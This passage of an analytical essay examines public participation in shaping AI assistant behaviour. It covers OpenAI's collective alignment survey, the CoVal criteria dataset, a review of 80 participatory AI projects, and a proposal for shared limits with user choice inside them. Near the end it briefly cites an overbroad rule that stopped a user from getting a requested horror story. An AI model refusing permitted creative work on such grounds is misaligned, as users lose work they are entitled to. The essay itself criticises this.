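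OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want a model to pick up an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated approach missed this. But reading every answer by hand becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

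OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. It was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an online news item, the proposals it didn't adopt concerned political content tailored to an audience and erotica for adults. OpenAI has a fair argument for caution about the political content. The survey asked what people wanted in response to single prompts, and a person can want a persuasive message for her own campaign without wanting everyone to have a tool for mass manipulation. But participants had no chance to consider that argument, and OpenAI alone decided how much weight to give it.

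OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It focused on preferences that people shared and left disagreements for future research, conceding that in some cases no single default will satisfy everyone. If the woman and her neighbour had ranked the responses to a question about care homes in opposite orders, their disagreement would have been a reason to leave the rules unchanged.

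### Keeping disagreement on record

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides more data on that disagreement. In the same survey, participants rated criteria for a good response to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

It comes in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted an explanation of the Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and it includes neither participant's criterion for the Senegal question. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

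In the full version, the weight of a criterion is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. This gives a minority with strong views some influence. In practice it made little difference, because the two versions put responses in the same order about 90% of the time.

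Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new responses to 140 of the prompts, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. Scores from the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that gap is noise, because averaging many rankings cancels out careless choices. But the gap also means that a good summary of what a crowd wants may be only a modest guide to what one of its members wants.

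In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. Under one core criterion, the response should affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, and under another, it should avoid expressing personal opinions. GPT-5 Thinking asked the parent to describe the family's beliefs and offered wording for both affirming and traditional religious families. Its response met all four criteria, but none rewarded asking. There may be good reasons to limit what an assistant helps a parent tell a child, particularly for the child's sake. Still, training a model on these criteria would reward it for matching the crowd's view, not for finding out the parent's.

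Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare existing models, not to train new ones, and they warn that a higher score isn't always better. The main advantage of their method over a ranking is that anyone can read the criteria and object to a specific one.

### What eighty projects let people decide

The exercises at AI companies are part of a wider movement for participation in AI design. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an OECD post that does not represent the organisation's official views, summarises a review of 80 such initiatives. Most consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation and gave them no real power to decide.

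In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers. For each project, they asked why it involved people, what was open to discussion, who took part, and in what form. They placed the answers on a scale from *consult*, where people express preferences, through *include* and *collaborate*, to *own*, where participants help decide how the process itself works.

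| Feature | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants could influence the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders identified and chose the participants | 74 |
| The team engaged the same people more than once | 18 |
| Participants could influence the model's type, features, objectives or decision thresholds | 8 |
| The team involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
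| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero is partly due to selection, because Delgado and colleagues looked only at projects already defined as AI projects. The papers also come from academic databases, so the counts may not hold for companies' unpublished work. On the same scale, the Americans who wrote principles for Anthropic had more influence than people who only rank ready-made options, but the organisers still chose the voting rule, the training method and the tests. OpenAI's survey was closer to consultation.

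Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on these projects. Many wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time, money or support from managers. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of somebody's time, but thought that was still better than nothing. Another had asked selected participants to train models that made decisions for them, because nobody can vote a hundred times a day. Such a model can save people a lot of effort, but it again raises the problem of correction, since somebody has to notice when it no longer represents the person who trained it.

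The OECD post adds that participation tends to stop when a system is launched, although developers keep changing it. Its author is working with partners in Malawi on a voice-based system for reporting crises, and they intend community councils to oversee it, including decisions about updates. This would give the councils real authority, but the post describes the work as an early experiment and reports that travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows.

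### Whom to ask

Researchers also disagree about whether organisers should invite a cross-section of the public. Young (2025) argues in *Participatory AI?* that organisers should start with the people a system is most likely to harm. She thinks consulting the general public produces abstract opinions and can drown out people with more at stake. If 3% of adults were arranging care for a parent, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 of them, and an online survey would reach few of the parents. A meeting with care-home residents could reveal, for example, that AI assistants encourage families to settle everything before anyone talks to the parent.

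In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) study people who are indirectly connected to an AI system, such as those whose writing ends up in training data. They interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and describe three recurring figures: a reluctant contributor of data, an activist without support, and a well-meaning practitioner who tries to give others a say. They divide meaningful participation into three levels, each of which depends on those before it: being informed, consenting, and having *agency*, the ability to shape the outcome and one's own part in it.

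The woman's father may not even be on the lowest rung, since he may not know that she has described his health to an assistant. Twelve interviews can show how such problems arise, but not how common they are. Ajmani and colleagues also did not recruit a group of people whom a user had described to an assistant.

Organisers can reasonably reply that an assistant may serve millions of people in very different situations, and Young accepts that close partnerships with communities are difficult at that scale. A representative sample also avoids leaving a company to decide who counts as most affected. Huang and colleagues add that every participant in their process had an equal opportunity to propose statements and vote, which might make the result acceptable even to people who disagreed with it. However, participants had this opportunity only after the organisers had chosen the population and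 screened it.

Their best reply is that some rules have to be the same for everyone. A model needs default behavior before it has any information about its user, and as OpenAI points out, defaults are powerful. This is a good reason to ask the public what the defaults should be, but not to keep following them once the woman has explained what matters to her.

### Shared limits with individual choice inside them

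A developer could let the public set the limits of an assistant's behaviour and let each user's values decide what happens within them. Let *B* be the set of answers that the shared rules permit, and let *s*(*y*, *v*) measure how well answer *y* fits a user's values *v*. The assistant then gives

*y*\* = the answer in *B* with the highest *s*(*y*, *v*).

In the care-home case, the limits might rule out lying about the risk of a fall or helping anyone overrule a parent who can decide for himself. The woman and her neighbour could still get different advice within those limits, suited to their own values. Gârbacea similarly proposes keeping accuracy, safety and the protection of third parties fixed while adapting the rest.

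Such a design requires asking participants where a user's own choice should prevail, which none of the four processes set out to do. Suppose 60% of people want an assistant to put duty first and 40% want it to put the parent's wishes first, but 90% think each user should be able to choose. A vote on the best answer would give 40% of people an assistant that disagrees with them, whereas a vote on who should decide would let each user choose, as 90% want.

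Some indirect evidence supports the design. People in the American process broadly agreed on many general principles, which suggests that they could agree on limits. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which collected the Community Alignment data from representative samples totalling 15,000 people, found substantial variation in which answers people prefer. If people agree on principles but disagree on answers, it would be useful to combine shared limits with individual choice. But the studies used different people and questions, and neither tested that combination.

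OpenAI writes of setting "the boundaries of personalization" and already offers custom personalities within them. It suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. If a user picked her own default, the system wouldn't have to guess her type, but she would still need to be able to change its assumptions one at a time. In a memo on its experiment with the public, Anthropic suggests using the same method to tailor models to specific communities. That would help where a community differs from the country around it, but a user who partly disagrees with her community would still get its rules.

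The limits can also be wrong. A rule against frightening people, meant to prevent unwanted horror, stopped a user from getting the story they had asked for. A limit should therefore come with a reason, such as harm to others, that people can check against particular cases. Users also need a way to challenge it after launch, when they have seen what it prevents.

A direct test would compare an assistant with a single publicly chosen default, one that adapts to its user without publicly set limits, and one that adapts within limits the participants set. People would use them for real decisions and judge the advice, and researchers would also ask relatives affected by those decisions what they thought of it. After a month, the participants could vote on the limits again. If many voted to loosen a limit after running into it, the original vote would have been a poor guide to what they could accept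 in practice.
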